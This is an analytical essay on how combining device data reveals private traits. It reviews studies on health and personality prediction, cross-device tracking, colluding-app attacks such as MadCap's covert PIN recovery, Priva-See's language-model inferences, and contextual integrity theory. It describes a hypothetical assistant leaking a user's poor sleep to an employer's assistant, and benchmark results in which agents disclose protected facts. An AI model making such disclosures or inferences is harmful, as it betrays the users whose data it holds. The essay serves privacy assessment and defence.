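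In the last column, even a flag for pregnancy is wrong most of the time, but a snooper can make flags more reliable by choosing a stricter cut-off. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people are pregnant and the cut-off falsely flags only 1% of the others. The combined model would flag about 185 pregnant people and 95 who are not, so a flag would be right about two times in three. The model would miss most of the pregnancies, but that wouldn't matter to a manager who only wants to avoid promoting someone about to go on leave. With the same cut-off, flags for mild depression would be right about one time in four. These figures depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption, which is least trustworthy at the extremes, so an assessor with access to the model should measure them directly.

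The score for predicting pregnancy also depends on whom the researchers compared the pregnant participants with. A simple baseline that combined averages of the watch data with age, sex and body mass index already reached 0.804. If the comparison group includes men and older women, part of any such score comes from identifying women of about thirty.

A related problem affects the near-perfect AUC of 0.999 for biological sex. Apple's software uses age and sex to calculate some of the 27 measurements, so the input already contains information about sex. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a check on the model.

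The medication results may matter most for Ana. SensorFM reached 0.819 for whether someone takes a drug for mental health, well above its 0.726 for mild depression. Erturk and colleagues found that the pulse signal detects antidepressant use well and that behaviour data adds little. Perhaps the drugs affect the heart more consistently than depression affects behaviour. If so, Ana's treatment could be easier to detect than her illness, and detecting the treatment would reveal the illness.

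### Character

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) logged 25 million events on the phones of 624 volunteers over 30 days. They tried to predict the volunteers' questionnaire scores from six kinds of behaviour, including calls and messages, music, app use and movement.

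The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.37 for extraversion, 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. It was only 0.05 for agreeableness, so the models effectively failed to predict that trait. For emotional stability, they could predict only two narrower components. Some of the clues are easy to believe, such as frequent outgoing calls for extraversion, but others are stranger. For example, people who unplugged their phones with more charge in the battery tended to score higher on love of order.

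The abstract's figures of 0.37 for broad traits and 0.40 for their narrower components are the results for the best-predicted trait, extraversion, and the best-predicted component, sociableness, though readers often take them as typical. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) repeats them in its introduction as if they covered personality in general. Its own analysis of 21 studies is a better guide to typical accuracy, with 0.35 for extraversion and 0.23 to 0.25 for the other traits. Even these figures may be too high, because Marengo and colleagues took the best-performing model from each study and searched only for published work.

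A correlation of 0.37 means that the predictions account for about 14% of the variation in scores, since 0.37² is 0.14. For a single person, it is more useful to ask how often the model would correctly say whether she is above or below average. If the scores follow bell curves, the answer is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

which is 62% for extraversion and about 58% for a trait with a correlation of 0.24. A coin would get 50%.

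The same correlation is much more useful for selecting groups than for judging individuals. If an advertiser picked the 10% of users with the highest predicted extraversion, the group's average would be about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the norm. Roughly one in four of its members would still be less extraverted than average. Those errors would matter little to the advertiser, but much more to an employer using the same list to choose a sales manager, and to the applicants.

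Combining data improves personality predictions modestly. Marengo and colleagues found that studies predicted every trait except neuroticism better when they combined several features in one model. That exception matters in Ana's case because neuroticism is the trait closest to anxiety and low mood. Call and text logs predicted extraversion better than other kinds of phone data did, so a company with only those logs may already have most of what it needs to infer that trait.

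Since 2020 researchers have also begun to use device data to predict the consequences of personality directly, without estimating personality first. *Everyday Smartphone Behaviors Predict Life Outcomes* compared how well phone data and a Big Five questionnaire predicted 42 outcomes in 752 people chosen to resemble the German population. Phone data did better for 10% of the outcomes and about equally well for another 50%, with correlations up to 0.34. It was particularly good at predicting compulsive phone use, substance abuse and socioeconomic status, while the questionnaire was better for well-being and other subjective outcomes. Phone data may therefore reveal more about whether someone drinks too much, which many people would rather keep private, than about whether they are happy.

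### Labels, volunteers and repeat measurements

Nearly all of these studies check their predictions against what people said about themselves. If someone conceals her depression on a questionnaire, the researchers count her as healthy and record an error if the model flags her. We therefore learn little from the published accuracy about people who hide their condition, and they have the most privacy at stake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether self-reports are a valid measure of depression. Clinical diagnoses would be better, but they are harder to get and less frequent.

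The volunteers are unusual too. *Person-related selection bias in mobile sensing research* found that younger people, men, people who score high on openness and people who score low on neuroticism are more willing to take part. The effects were small to moderate, much as in online surveys, but they mean that the studies have too few anxious people, whom the mood models are supposed to find. Apple's participants all own an iPhone and a watch, and neither Apple's nor Google's researchers claim that their models would work on another maker's devices. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) compares a dataset from the Global South with two from the Global North, and describes itself as the first study of whether anxiety models work elsewhere.

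A model should also give the same person a similar score a month later, unless she has changed. Few studies check this. Apel (2026), who is working on estimating reasoning ability from phone data, notes that the field has no established standard for measuring reliability. Without one, a change that an assistant reports in someone's character may only be noise.

### What holds for one person and how much fusion adds

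Inferences about home, workplace, usual hours and approximate sleep are reliable enough to treat as known once an assistant has a few weeks of location or movement data that clearly belongs to one person. Inferences about pregnancy, employment and some medications are less reliable, but a flag for one of these can be more likely right than wrong if the recipient sets a strict cut-off or already has a reason for suspicion. Inferences about depression, stress and infection are weaker still, and a single flag should count as a hint. Personality scores are useful only for groups, except perhaps at the extremes of extraversion.

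An assistant with a year of Ana's records can compare her with her own past, which avoids some of the problems of comparing her with students in Seattle. Stanford HAI's *What Your Phone Knows Could Help Scientists Understand Your Health* (2026) describes work that relates changes in a person's phone use to week-by-week changes in that person's mental health. But Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that modeling a population is different from forecasting for one individual, and call for studies that follow people over time.

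An assessor estimating depression from sensors alone could reasonably start with a combined likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 3.3. The lower figure suits a recipient applying a model to a new population, and the higher one suits a well-tested model used on the devices it was built for. Multiplying separate ratios for each device would usually overstate the evidence. In the studies that measured it, a second source typically added a little, with pregnancy as the main exception, and some of the gain within GLOBEM disappeared in data from a new year.

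These numbers are for sensor data, but an assistant also reads its owner's messages. None of the studies gave its model those messages, and none combined data from a phone, a watch, a speaker and a work account. Data from Ana's watch might raise the estimated probability that she is depressed from 5% to 15%. An email confirming her appointment with a psychiatrist would raise it much further, and her assistant can find that email with a search.

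## Examining attacks that combine data from several sources

Ana's own assistant can search her email because she has signed in to it. An outside company that wants to combine her data must first work out which phone, laptop and television are hers. Advertising firms were doing this more than a decade ago to target ads and to learn whether an ad on one device led to a sale on another.

### Matching devices to one person

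A collector can match devices through logins or through statistics. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) calls login matching deterministic because an explicit identifier passes from one service to another, and statistical matching probabilistic because each match comes with a degree of confidence.

If Ana logs in to a social network on her phone and her laptop, the network can tell that the same person uses both. If other websites carry the network's share button, the network can also record her visits to them from either device, whether or not she clicks the button. A company she has never logged in to can do the same if websites send it her email address. They often send a *hash* instead, a fixed-length code that is hard to turn back into the address. But the same address always gives the same code, so the company can use the hash to link her devices and visits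 as well as it could with the address itself.

Login matching can still go wrong. If Ana checks her email on a friend's laptop, the email provider may add the laptop to her list of devices.

Statistical matching uses patterns to infer which devices belong to the same person. *Cross-Device Tracking* (Brookman, Rouge and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a phone that shares an internet address with one computer during working hours and with another at nights and weekends, which suggests that one person uses all three. Customers in a coffee shop also share an address, so companies look for further signs, such as similar browsing habits. According to *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), trackers also filter out false matches by ignoring commercial address ranges and setting time limits.

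The published accuracy figures look high. In *A Privacy Analysis of Cross-device Tracking*, Zimmeck, Li and colleagues (2017) matched phones to desktop computers using data from 126 people and reached an F1 score of 0.91. (F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. If both are 91%, F1 is 0.91.) *Talon* (2018) mentions competition entries with over 90% accuracy, and Brookman and colleagues cite estimates of up to 97.3%.

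These figures depend on how many devices the matcher has to choose from. A matcher that mistakes one wrong computer in 10,000 for the right one would make about one false match for every 80 phones when choosing among 126 computers, but about 100 false matches for every phone when choosing among a million. *GraphTrack* (2022) tested a method on a much larger group of 154,000 people with two to five devices each. It can link two devices without learning from confirmed pairs, by requiring each to be among the other's closest matches. In one test, it still reached an accuracy of 0.72 when 10% of each device's browsing history belonged to other devices.

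A shared home address only narrows the search to one household. The person using a tablet there could be Ana or her brother, as was the case with the smart speaker.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Alongside a November 2015 workshop on cross-device tracking held by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Brookman and colleagues at the FTC visited 100 popular websites from two virtual computers that appeared to share a home network. They logged in as the same invented person wherever they could. Both computers sent data to 861 outside domains, so each domain had a chance to link the two computers. Sixteen sites sent the invented person's email address or username, or a hash of one, to a total of 60 outside domains. Only three of the 100 sites had privacy policies that explicitly discussed letting other companies track people across devices.

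Brookman and colleagues did not observe anyone linking the two computers. A company can match devices on its own servers, where users can't see it, so the study measured the opportunity to link devices rather than how often companies did so. Vekaria and colleagues list measuring actual linking as an open problem, because the matching methods are secret and outsiders have no correct answers to check them against.

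Two FTC actions soon afterwards concerned television. In March 2016 the FTC (2016) sent warning letters to 12 app developers whose apps appeared to contain code from a company called Silverpush. The code could use a phone's microphone to detect inaudible signals in television adverts. Detecting one would reveal what was on and that the phone was near that television. The apps asked for microphone access without any apparent need. The letters concerned what the code could do, because Silverpush had said that its service was not in use in the US.

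The other action concerned data that a company was already selling. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017) alleged that the manufacturer Vizio had recorded second by second what people watched on more than 10 million televisions. Vizio gave the televisions' internet addresses to a data aggregator, which identified the household and supplied Vizio's clients with details such as age, income and marital status. From March 2016, clients could also use the viewing data to target ads to people's other devices. Vizio's contracts prohibited clients from re-identifying households by name, but clients could still combine a household's viewing history with its income and marital status without knowing the name. PBS reported that the settlement required Vizio to destroy the data it had gathered before March 2016.

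Assistants remove most of the work of linking a user's devices. When Ana signs in to the same assistant on her phone, watch and laptop, she links them herself, more reliably than an advertiser could. A collector without such a login could persuade her to install its apps on each device, or have its own agent question her assistants.

### MadCap and colluding apps

*Multi-Device Context-Sensitive Attacks Against Privacy* (Barsallo Yi, Majors and colleagues, 2025) presents MadCap, a framework for attacks by apps that secretly cooperate. The attacker publishes apps that behave well until users trust them. Some then collect data on a watch, phone or television. A coordinating app, usually on the phone, controls when they do so and combines the results.

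Such attacks exploit the way Android handles permissions, which control an app's access to things like location and the microphone. Android asks the user before it grants sensitive permissions, but it grants others automatically, including internet access. It also handles each app's permissions separately. Barsallo Yi and colleagues cite earlier findings that people are more cautious about one app with several permissions than about several apps that have the same permissions between them. If the apps can exchange data, the risk is the same. An app can also read a watch's motion sensors without any permission.

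Barsallo Yi and colleagues surveyed 93 people about 16 situations in which an app combines data from several devices. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/67, presumably because only 67 people passed the control questions. Of these, 69% objected to an app that told the HR department what music someone listened to at work, and 66% objected to one that could tell a health insurer about disorders it had inferred from sleep and location. Only 28% objected to an app that worked out when someone preferred to exercise. The researchers conclude that people worry most about recipients with a direct connection to them, such as employers and insurers. That is plausible, but the situations also differed in what the app inferred, so the survey can't separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the inferred fact.

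A scan of participants' devices also found that they had granted many permissions they said they would refuse. The researchers put this mismatch at 60% for music apps and 49% for health and fitness apps.

They then examined the permissions of 193 popular watch apps and their companion phone apps:

| What the attacker wants to learn | App pairs with all the permissions needed | App pairs with some of them |
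|---|---|---|
| Sleep patterns | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Workout habits | 13.0% | 65.6% |
| Cash machine PIN | 12.5% | 64.6% |
| Dating preference | 5.7% | 74.0% |
| Conversations in meetings | 1.5% | 16.7% |

A pair with all the permissions is not necessarily doing anything wrong. A running app has good reason to read location and heart rate. The middle column therefore shows how many ordinary apps already have the access that an attack would need, and the right-hand column shows how many could contribute if another app supplied the rest. Neither is an estimate of how many apps collude. (Barsallo Yi and colleagues also state that 64% of the top 200 watch apps have a phone counterpart, which is hard to reconcile with 193 pairs.)

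#### The three prototypes

The researchers built three attacks. The first is designed to recover a PIN from the movements of a watch while its wearer is at a cash machine. The second uses heart rate and nearby voices in a bar or restaurant to predict which gender someone prefers to date. The third identifies when and where someone exercises.

Barsallo Yi and colleagues measured how much power the prototypes used, but not how often the prototypes' conclusions were right. The 80% to 90% accuracy they give for PINs comes from earlier experiments, as do their figures for recognising gender from speech, which are 94% for men and 88% for women.

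The PIN attack is plausible given that earlier work, but all the information about the digits comes from the watch. The phone's location only tells the attacker when to record the watch's movements. This makes the attack easier to carry out and harder to notice, because the attacker doesn't have to search a whole day of movements for a few keystrokes.

The dating attack is much more doubtful. A user's heart may beat faster in a bar because she is attracted to her companion, but alcohol, a flight of stairs or an argument could have the same effect. If there are four people at the table, her pulse doesn't show which of them she is reacting to. Suppose the attacker identifies the right companion 80% of the time, that companion's gender 90% of the time, and the user's feelings 70% of the time. If these errors are independent, all three steps would be right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.9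 × 0.7 = 0.50), which is less accurate than assuming that everyone is straight.

The workout attack is the easiest to believe because the devices record the activity almost directly. The researchers' method needs at least a week of data, and they give no error rate.

MadCap's energy measurements are more solid. Users may notice an app that records constantly because it drains the battery, so MadCap's apps wait for a trigger such as a nearby cash machine. On a Google Pixel Watch, the PIN attack used 0.31% of the battery per hour while active. MadCap assumes 4.4 five-minute visits to a cash machine a week, or 22 of the week's 10,080 minutes, which lowers the average drain to about 0.0007% per hour. The dating attack's average drain on the phone fell from 2.8% to 0.29% per hour. These savings assume that the trigger never goes off by mistake, but even with a fairly inaccurate trigger, the battery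 drain would be hard to notice.

Warnings helped only a little. In a mock app store, 52 people without warnings installed 381 malicious apps, while 51 people warned about sensitive permissions and possible collusion installed 352, about 6% fewer per person. PerQry, a tool from the same project, answers users' questions by comparing them with Android's descriptions of the permissions. It can tell users that an app may read their heart rate, but not that heart rate may reveal emotions, because the descriptions don't cover what someone could infer from the data.

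### Priva-See and the contents of one phone

In September 2026, Radway, Robert and colleagues published *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, which tested such inferences on real people's data. They studied Priva-See, an app that shows people what a language model can infer from their phones. The 465 participants, all US adults, gave the app access to their current location, at least some of their photos, contacts and calendar, and, on iPhones, their reminders. The app uploaded only ten photos per person, chosen for their likely sensitivity.

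Two Llama models, which Meta released in 2024, drew inferences from each type of data separately. A further step picked out those that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate, and the app showed each participant five. That makes about 2,325 inferences in all, which participants rated as follows:

| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
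| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Some of the inferences were very private. About 8.5% were about medical conditions and 2.6% about mental health. But many of the most invasive ones required only a single record and some general knowledge, as an inference from a pharmacy receipt for an antidepressant would. The model inferred that one calendar's owner had ADHD from an entry celebrating two months on Concerta. Another calendar listed appointments with a psychiatrist.

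Because the models worked on each data type before the selection step, the study mostly tests what access to several sources on one phone can reveal. It provides much less evidence about fusion. A few of the models' explanations cite two sources, but the second may add very little. In one case the model inferred a child with a genetic condition from a contact at a paediatric genetics service "combined with" the user's region, though the region presumably made almost no difference.

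Other inferences just repeated a base rate. The model inferred that one participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members live in the area. The participant confirmed it, but the model would have made the same guess about everyone on the same street.

#### Statements that fit many people

Nearly a quarter of the inferences (23.9%) were about the user "or someone close to them", which makes a statement much easier to get right. If 5% of people are depressed and cases are independent, "you are depressed" is true of 5% of people, while "you or someone close to you is depressed" is true of about 43% of people with ten close friends and relatives. A participant could honestly rate such a statement accurate even if the model had no data from her phone.

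People accept vague descriptions as being about them in particular, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. One of Priva-See's inferences described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, probably with dependents. Others were far more specific, including one that gave a car insurance policy number. Radway and colleagues discuss this range, but their overall accuracy figure of 48.8% counts vague and specific inferences equally. They could have controlled for the Barnum effect by also showing each participant some inferences drawn from a stranger's phone. If participants rated 30% of those accurate as well, much of the 48.8% would not depend on their own data.

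The comparison with data brokers has a similar problem. Radway and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Neumann and others in which brokers averaged 24.4% accuracy on gender and age brackets. The brokers had to answer a fixed question, and an age bracket is either right or wrong. Priva-See's topics could differ from person to person, and the people it described judged whether its statements fitted. Priva-See may well be better than a broker, since a calendar usually reveals more than a browsing history, but a fair test would have both estimate the same facts about the same people.

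Radway and colleagues call their accuracy figures a lower bound because technology companies have more data and computing power. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024. But Priva-See showed only the five inferences its selection step rated highly, and a lender that wants every customer's income has to use the weak guesses too. Wrong assumptions about income were the most common error, at 33.3% of the inaccuracies. Another 11.9% were about the wrong person, which shows that linkage can fail even when all the data comes from one person's phone. In one case, the model mistook a participant's daughter, photographed beside a horse, for the participant, and inferred that the participant probably owned or rode one.

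#### Effects on willingness to share

Before and after using Priva-See, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to each type of data. Comfort fell for all four types. For a typical participant, the odds of giving a higher rating fell by about two-thirds for photos and by 40% for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. In a separate question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they wouldn't.

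Participants stated these intentions just after an app had tried to guess their secrets. They may also have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers, as Radway and colleagues acknowledge. Their behaviour probably changed less than their stated intentions suggest, given how often MadCap's participants had granted permissions that they said they would refuse.

Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences about them but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant whose income the model had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. A privacy review that counts only correct inferences would miss this harm.

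### Questions to ask about a claimed attack

**Is there a single-source baseline?** A study should report how well the best single source does alone, for the same people and the same question. If a combined attack on Ana gives a probability of 65%, an assessor needs to know whether her watch alone would have given 17% or 60%. The study should also report how well someone could guess from age, sex and neighbourhood without reading any device. MadCap and Priva-See report neither baseline. Priva-See's accuracy was highest, at 62.3%, when the model's explanation mentioned area codes, and was 59.3% when it mentioned calendar entries. But these figures rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. To measure what the calendar contributes, researchers would have to run the system with and without it.

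An attack may need to match the devices, notice the right moment, collect the data and interpret it. Good results for each step in separate papers don't guarantee that the steps will work together. The steps may also fail together, so multiplying their accuracies is an unreliable way to estimate the accuracy of the whole attack. Noise in a bar, for instance, could both obscure voices and raise someone's heart rate. Priva-See ran every step of its process, from permission to conclusion, on participants' own phones, so it is better evidence than MadCap of what an app could infer. However, it never had to match devices.

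Participants can supply the ground truth for some inferences, such as whether they own a horse. But as in the sensing studies, they may deny an illness they are hiding, and they can't confirm one that nobody has diagnosed. Radway and colleagues also asked participants only about the five inferences on the screen, so nobody knows how many private states the system missed. It would be better to ask participants about a fixed list of private states before the attack runs, and then count the states it finds, misses and wrongly adds. Those counts give the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio. For device matching, the ground truth should come from households that have told the researchers who uses which device. Some companies check their statistical matches against another company's logins, but a couple who share an account will look like one person in both the matches and the logins.

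## Deciding which inferences and disclosures are appropriate

Who may know about Ana's depression is a separate question from how accurately someone can infer it. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the answer depends on who passes the information to whom, and on what terms.

### The theory and its test for new practices

The theory of contextual integrity began with a puzzle about surveillance in public. If anyone in the street can see Ana walk into a clinic, it is hard to explain why recording her there on camera would be wrong. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, answered that every area of life has its own norms about information, an idea she built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice". Some of these norms cover which facts are appropriate to reveal in a context, and others cover where those facts may go afterwards.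 Breaking either kind violates privacy, even in a public street.

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum denies that privacy is a right to control personal information or a right to keep other people from it. What people care about most, she argues, is that information flows appropriately. Each norm about a flow has five parameters, which Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets out as follows:

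- the *subject*, whom the information is about
- the *sender*
- the *recipient*
- the *information type*, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a grade
- the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information may flow, such as consent or confidentiality

Norms identify people by role because a doctor, for example, has duties and faces expectations that an unspecified person does not. If a description of a disclosure omits a parameter, we may not be able to tell whether the disclosure is appropriate. "Ana's sleep record goes to a doctor, in confidence" omits whether the doctor works for her insurer, which could make the disclosure inappropriate.

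Transmission principles are the least familiar of the five. Consent, which privacy policies rely on heavily, is one of many, and reciprocity is another. Passers-by can usually see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching a camera's recording, so the camera makes observation less reciprocal.

To judge a new practice, an assessor takes three steps:

1. Describe the flows it creates, using all five parameters, and compare them with the existing norms.
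2. If any parameter departs from those norms, presume that the practice violates privacy.
3. Test that presumption by asking who gains and loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the context.

Nissenbaum thinks most privacy debates overlook the purposes of the context. People usually defend medical confidentiality by pointing to the harm that exposure does to patients, and others then weigh that harm against the interests of employers or advertisers. But patients who fear exposure may also lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own and other people's health and makes medicine less effective. The same reasoning can also support disclosure without the patient's consent, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

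### One norm written in logic

Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum turned the theory into a formal language in 2006, so that people could reason precisely about the rules in privacy law. Nissenbaum gives an example from HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A hospital or other body that the law covers may disclose psychotherapy notes to the patient they describe only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved it beforehand. In simplified notation, for any sender *p*, recipient *r* and message *m*:

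covered-body(p) ∧ patient(r) ∧ send(p, r, m) ∧ contains(m, r, psychotherapy-notes) → *earlier*, ∃d: psychiatrist-of(d, r) ∧ send(d, p, approval)

The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "only if", and ∃d means "there is some person d". The part before the arrow identifies a flow by its sender, recipient, subject and information type, and the part after it is the transmission principle. The patient is both recipient and subject here, so *r* appears in both places. Because of the word "earlier", an approval that arrives the next day doesn't count.

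This norm forbids a flow unless a condition holds. Other norms permit flows, and a message is proper if at least one norm permits it and no norm forbids it. A program can check such rules quickly once it knows what each message contains. When an assistant writes ordinary sentences, most of the work is determining what they contain. For example, a program has to decide whether "Ana would rather not meet before eleven" contains health information, even though the sentence has no medical term in it.

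### Ana's three flows

Suppose Ana's health assistant receives her sleep record from her watch. It indiscreetly replies to her employer's calendar assistant that she slept badly and should have no meetings before eleven, and the calendar assistant passes this on to her manager. Ana is the subject of the information at each step.

| Sender and recipient | Information type | Transmission principle | Verdict |
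|---|---|---|---|
| Watch to Ana's health assistant | Nightly sleep record | Ana turned on sharing, for her own use | Fits the norm |
| Health assistant to employer's calendar assistant | Poor sleep, a possible sign of illness | A routine request for free hours, without Ana's agreement | Breaks the norm |
| Calendar assistant to manager | The same | An ordinary work message, with no duty of confidence | Breaks the norm |

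The harm occurs in the second flow, when the information reaches the calendar assistant. That assistant acts for the employer, so a check on what it tells the manager would come too late.

Changing one parameter can reverse the verdict on the second flow:

- **Recipient.** If the calendar assistant were Ana's own, the information would stay among her own tools, and the first breach would occur when that assistant wrote to her manager.
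- **Information type.** A list of free hours is something colleagues exchange every day, so sending only that fits the norm.
- **Transmission principle.** Ana might want a later start on medical grounds and ask her assistant to explain this to the company's occupational health service in confidence. That would be her decision to disclose, on terms that suit the information.
- **Sender.** Ana can tell her manager about her sleep herself. Her psychiatrist can't, unless she agrees.

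Changing whom the information is about can make a disclosure inappropriate. If Ana's brother made the night-time requests to the speaker, even her full consent would not cover telling her employer about them, because her brother has not agreed to it.

In the last step of the test, the employer could try to defend the second flow by arguing that knowing why Ana avoids mornings might help a kind manager lighten her workload. But the exchange was meant to find a meeting time, and the hours alone are enough for that. Employees who learn that data from their watches reaches their employer may also take the watches off or stop asking their assistants about their health, which would defeat the purpose of the first flow.

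### Whether an inference is a flow

Ana's assistant follows the norm when it sends her free hours, but the calendar assistant can combine them with older calendars to conclude that she may be ill. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information "from party (or parties) to party". Read literally, this definition excludes a conclusion that forms inside one assistant, so the theory doesn't cover it until somebody discloses it. That might be acceptable, since Nissenbaum (2007) presented contextual integrity as a way to evaluate transfers of information and not as a full definition of privacy. But it would leave out much of what people fear from employers and insurers, who can act on a conclusion without telling anyone.

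Her later work examines the problem through what she calls the *data food chain*, in which someone derives higher-order data from lower-order data. The calendar assistant does this if it derives an illness from Ana's free hours.

Nissenbaum argues that a company can violate privacy by inferring something new from data, even if it holds the original data legitimately. Companies that profit from such inferences usually reason that this can't violate privacy. By that reasoning, when the retailer Target inferred from purchases of toiletries and vitamins which customers were pregnant, the pregnancies needed no more protection than the purchases. But the statistics linking vitamins to pregnancy show only that the inference is possible. To decide whether the retailer may have the result, an assessor has to apply the norms for information about pregnancy. Similarly, if the norm is that Facebook learns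 a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, inferring it from the user's friends bypasses the norm.

Something harmless in itself can also come to need protection once people use it to cause harm. After bombers used ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, the US government proposed that people buying more than a set amount should have to register. Americans began to guard their Social Security numbers more closely after criminals misused them. Similarly, if employers routinely used free hours to detect illness, Ana's free hours would deserve more protection than they get now.

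A workable rule for assistants follows from this, although Nissenbaum doesn't state it in these terms. *An inference counts as a flow when it gives a fact to a party who didn't have it.* When the employer's assistant infers that Ana is depressed, the employer gains health information about her, and an assessor should judge that as if someone had told the employer. When Ana's own assistant infers the same thing for her alone, no other party gains the information. But if the assistant saves the inference where the company that runs it can read it, the company becomes a recipient.

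This rule does not condemn a colleague who notices that Ana looks tired. Nissenbaum's example of a shopping trolley helps explain why. Ten people who each glance into the trolley on a different day do not raise the same privacy concern as one party that records its contents every time. Ana can see her colleague looking, whereas the calendar assistant keeps all its records and compares them over months.

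Some inferences are hard to judge even with the rule. Raw sensor readings have no meaning to which a norm could apply. Nissenbaum describes a maker of lighting and heating controls who could not see what privacy had to do with temperature, light and motion sensors, although their readings can show who is in a room. When a system is designed, nobody may know what a later model will infer from such data. She asks for openness about derivations and wants data processors to have to prove that they do no harm, including to people they misclassify, but she offers these as principles to develop, not as a solution.

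An inference can also be harmful without a familiar name like "depression". Data brokers invented the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated rural people with low net worth. Nissenbaum treats such invented labels the same way as natural categories because companies use both to single people out. The same argument would apply to an employer's assistant that filed Ana under "low morning engagement" and offered her fewer projects. Nissenbaum leaves open the harder case of a system that treats people differently without forming any category a person could name.

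Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, *use*, and Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". She worries that one company can buy another and so acquire data that it could never properly have received. The parameter would also help with Ana's free hours. The calendar assistant could use them to book a meeting or to estimate her health, and the first five parameters would be the same in both cases. With the sixth, a norm could allow the first use and forbid the second. Writing "for scheduling only" into the transmission principle might work instead, but either way the restriction has to keep applying to the data after it arrives.

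### Objections to the theory

Personal assistants that negotiate with each other are so new that they have hardly any settled norms. An assessor has to borrow norms from an older practice, and the choice of practice can decide the result. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, makes this point about search engines. Privacy scholars compared Google to a public library, where readers expect discretion. Google might reply that its users are customers, or an audience for advertisers, and the theory of contextual integrity has no rule for choosing between these descriptions. The employer's calendar assistant could likewise resemble a receptionist, who needs only the hours, or a manager, who might naturally ask why someone avoids mornings.

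Nissenbaum has since conceded that many new practices have no good counterpart. She replies that an assessor can map the information flows and then consider interests, values and purposes directly. This approach works tolerably well in Ana's case. Even if the manager is the right comparison, a manager who asks Ana gives her the chance to say "I'd rather not go into it", and her assistant's answer took that chance away.

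A second objection to going straight to values is that people disagree about them. The sociologist James Rule, whom Diamantis cites, doubts that conscientious analysts with the same facts would reach the same conclusions. Diamantis adds that, under the theory, a judge must weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values without a ranking of them. In Nissenbaum's defence, some disagreement disappears when the question specifies all the relevant details. She points to two large studies that varied the theory's five parameters in short descriptions of data practices. All five affected people's responses, and descriptions that left some out were open to different readings. Two people who argue about "sharing sleep data" may be imagining different recipients. If they still disagree after hearing all the details, an assistant, unlike a judge, can ask its user before it answers.

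The third objection is that the theory presumes in favour of existing norms, which the powerful may have shaped to suit themselves. Those norms can also fail a minority. In an office where everyone chats about how they slept, a remark about a bad night does most people no harm but could keep Ana from being promoted. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte have argued that an analysis based on norms can miss the needs of vulnerable people.

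Nissenbaum accepts that the theory is conservative. She presumes that long-standing norms reflect a compromise among many interests, and relies on the evaluation in the last step to identify those that don't. For example, if employers inferred illness from calendars for five years and employees came to expect it, the practice could still fail the evaluation because it deters people from seeking treatment.

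Diamantis doubts that this safeguard would survive in court. A company that loses can change its product and try again, while a practice that withstands a challenge can become part of the custom that judges consult next time. He also expects well-funded companies to exploit every uncertain step. These are predictions, since no court has adopted the theory as its rule, and he concedes that every other theory of privacy may be worse. But his predictions give an employer or regulator good reason to write down specific norms early, such as "no health inferences from calendar data", rather than weigh values anew in each case.

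### How well agents follow norms about explicit facts

In Ana's case an assistant must notice that an innocent-looking answer hints at an illness. An easier task is to keep back a sensitive fact that is already written in a note or an email. Four recent benchmarks test this, and agents often fail. (Tests in which someone must infer the secret are the subject of the next section.)

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) gave models a long list of remembered facts about an invented person, then tasks such as writing to a loan officer. Each fact may be necessary for one task and improper to disclose in another. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, which puts such facts in a user's calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps. AgentCIScope (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) has agents carry out longer office tasks with tools such as Gmail, Slack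 and Salesforce. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) had models speak for one employee in a group chat with colleagues.

| Benchmark | Test cases | What the rate measures | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | 10 people, averaging 147 facts and 45 tasks each | Facts that the model reveals in at least one wrong task, with five tries per task | 14.8% (GPT-4o), 69.1% (Qwen-3 32B) |
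| AgentCIBench | 117 scenarios in six apps | Scenarios in which the output includes a prohibited item | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7), 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| AgentCIScope | 936 tasks in 11 apps | Tasks in which a protected fact reaches a wrong recipient | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code), 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK) |
| MuPPET | 562 group chats | Replies that reveal private information | 39.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 69.2% (Qwen3 8B) |

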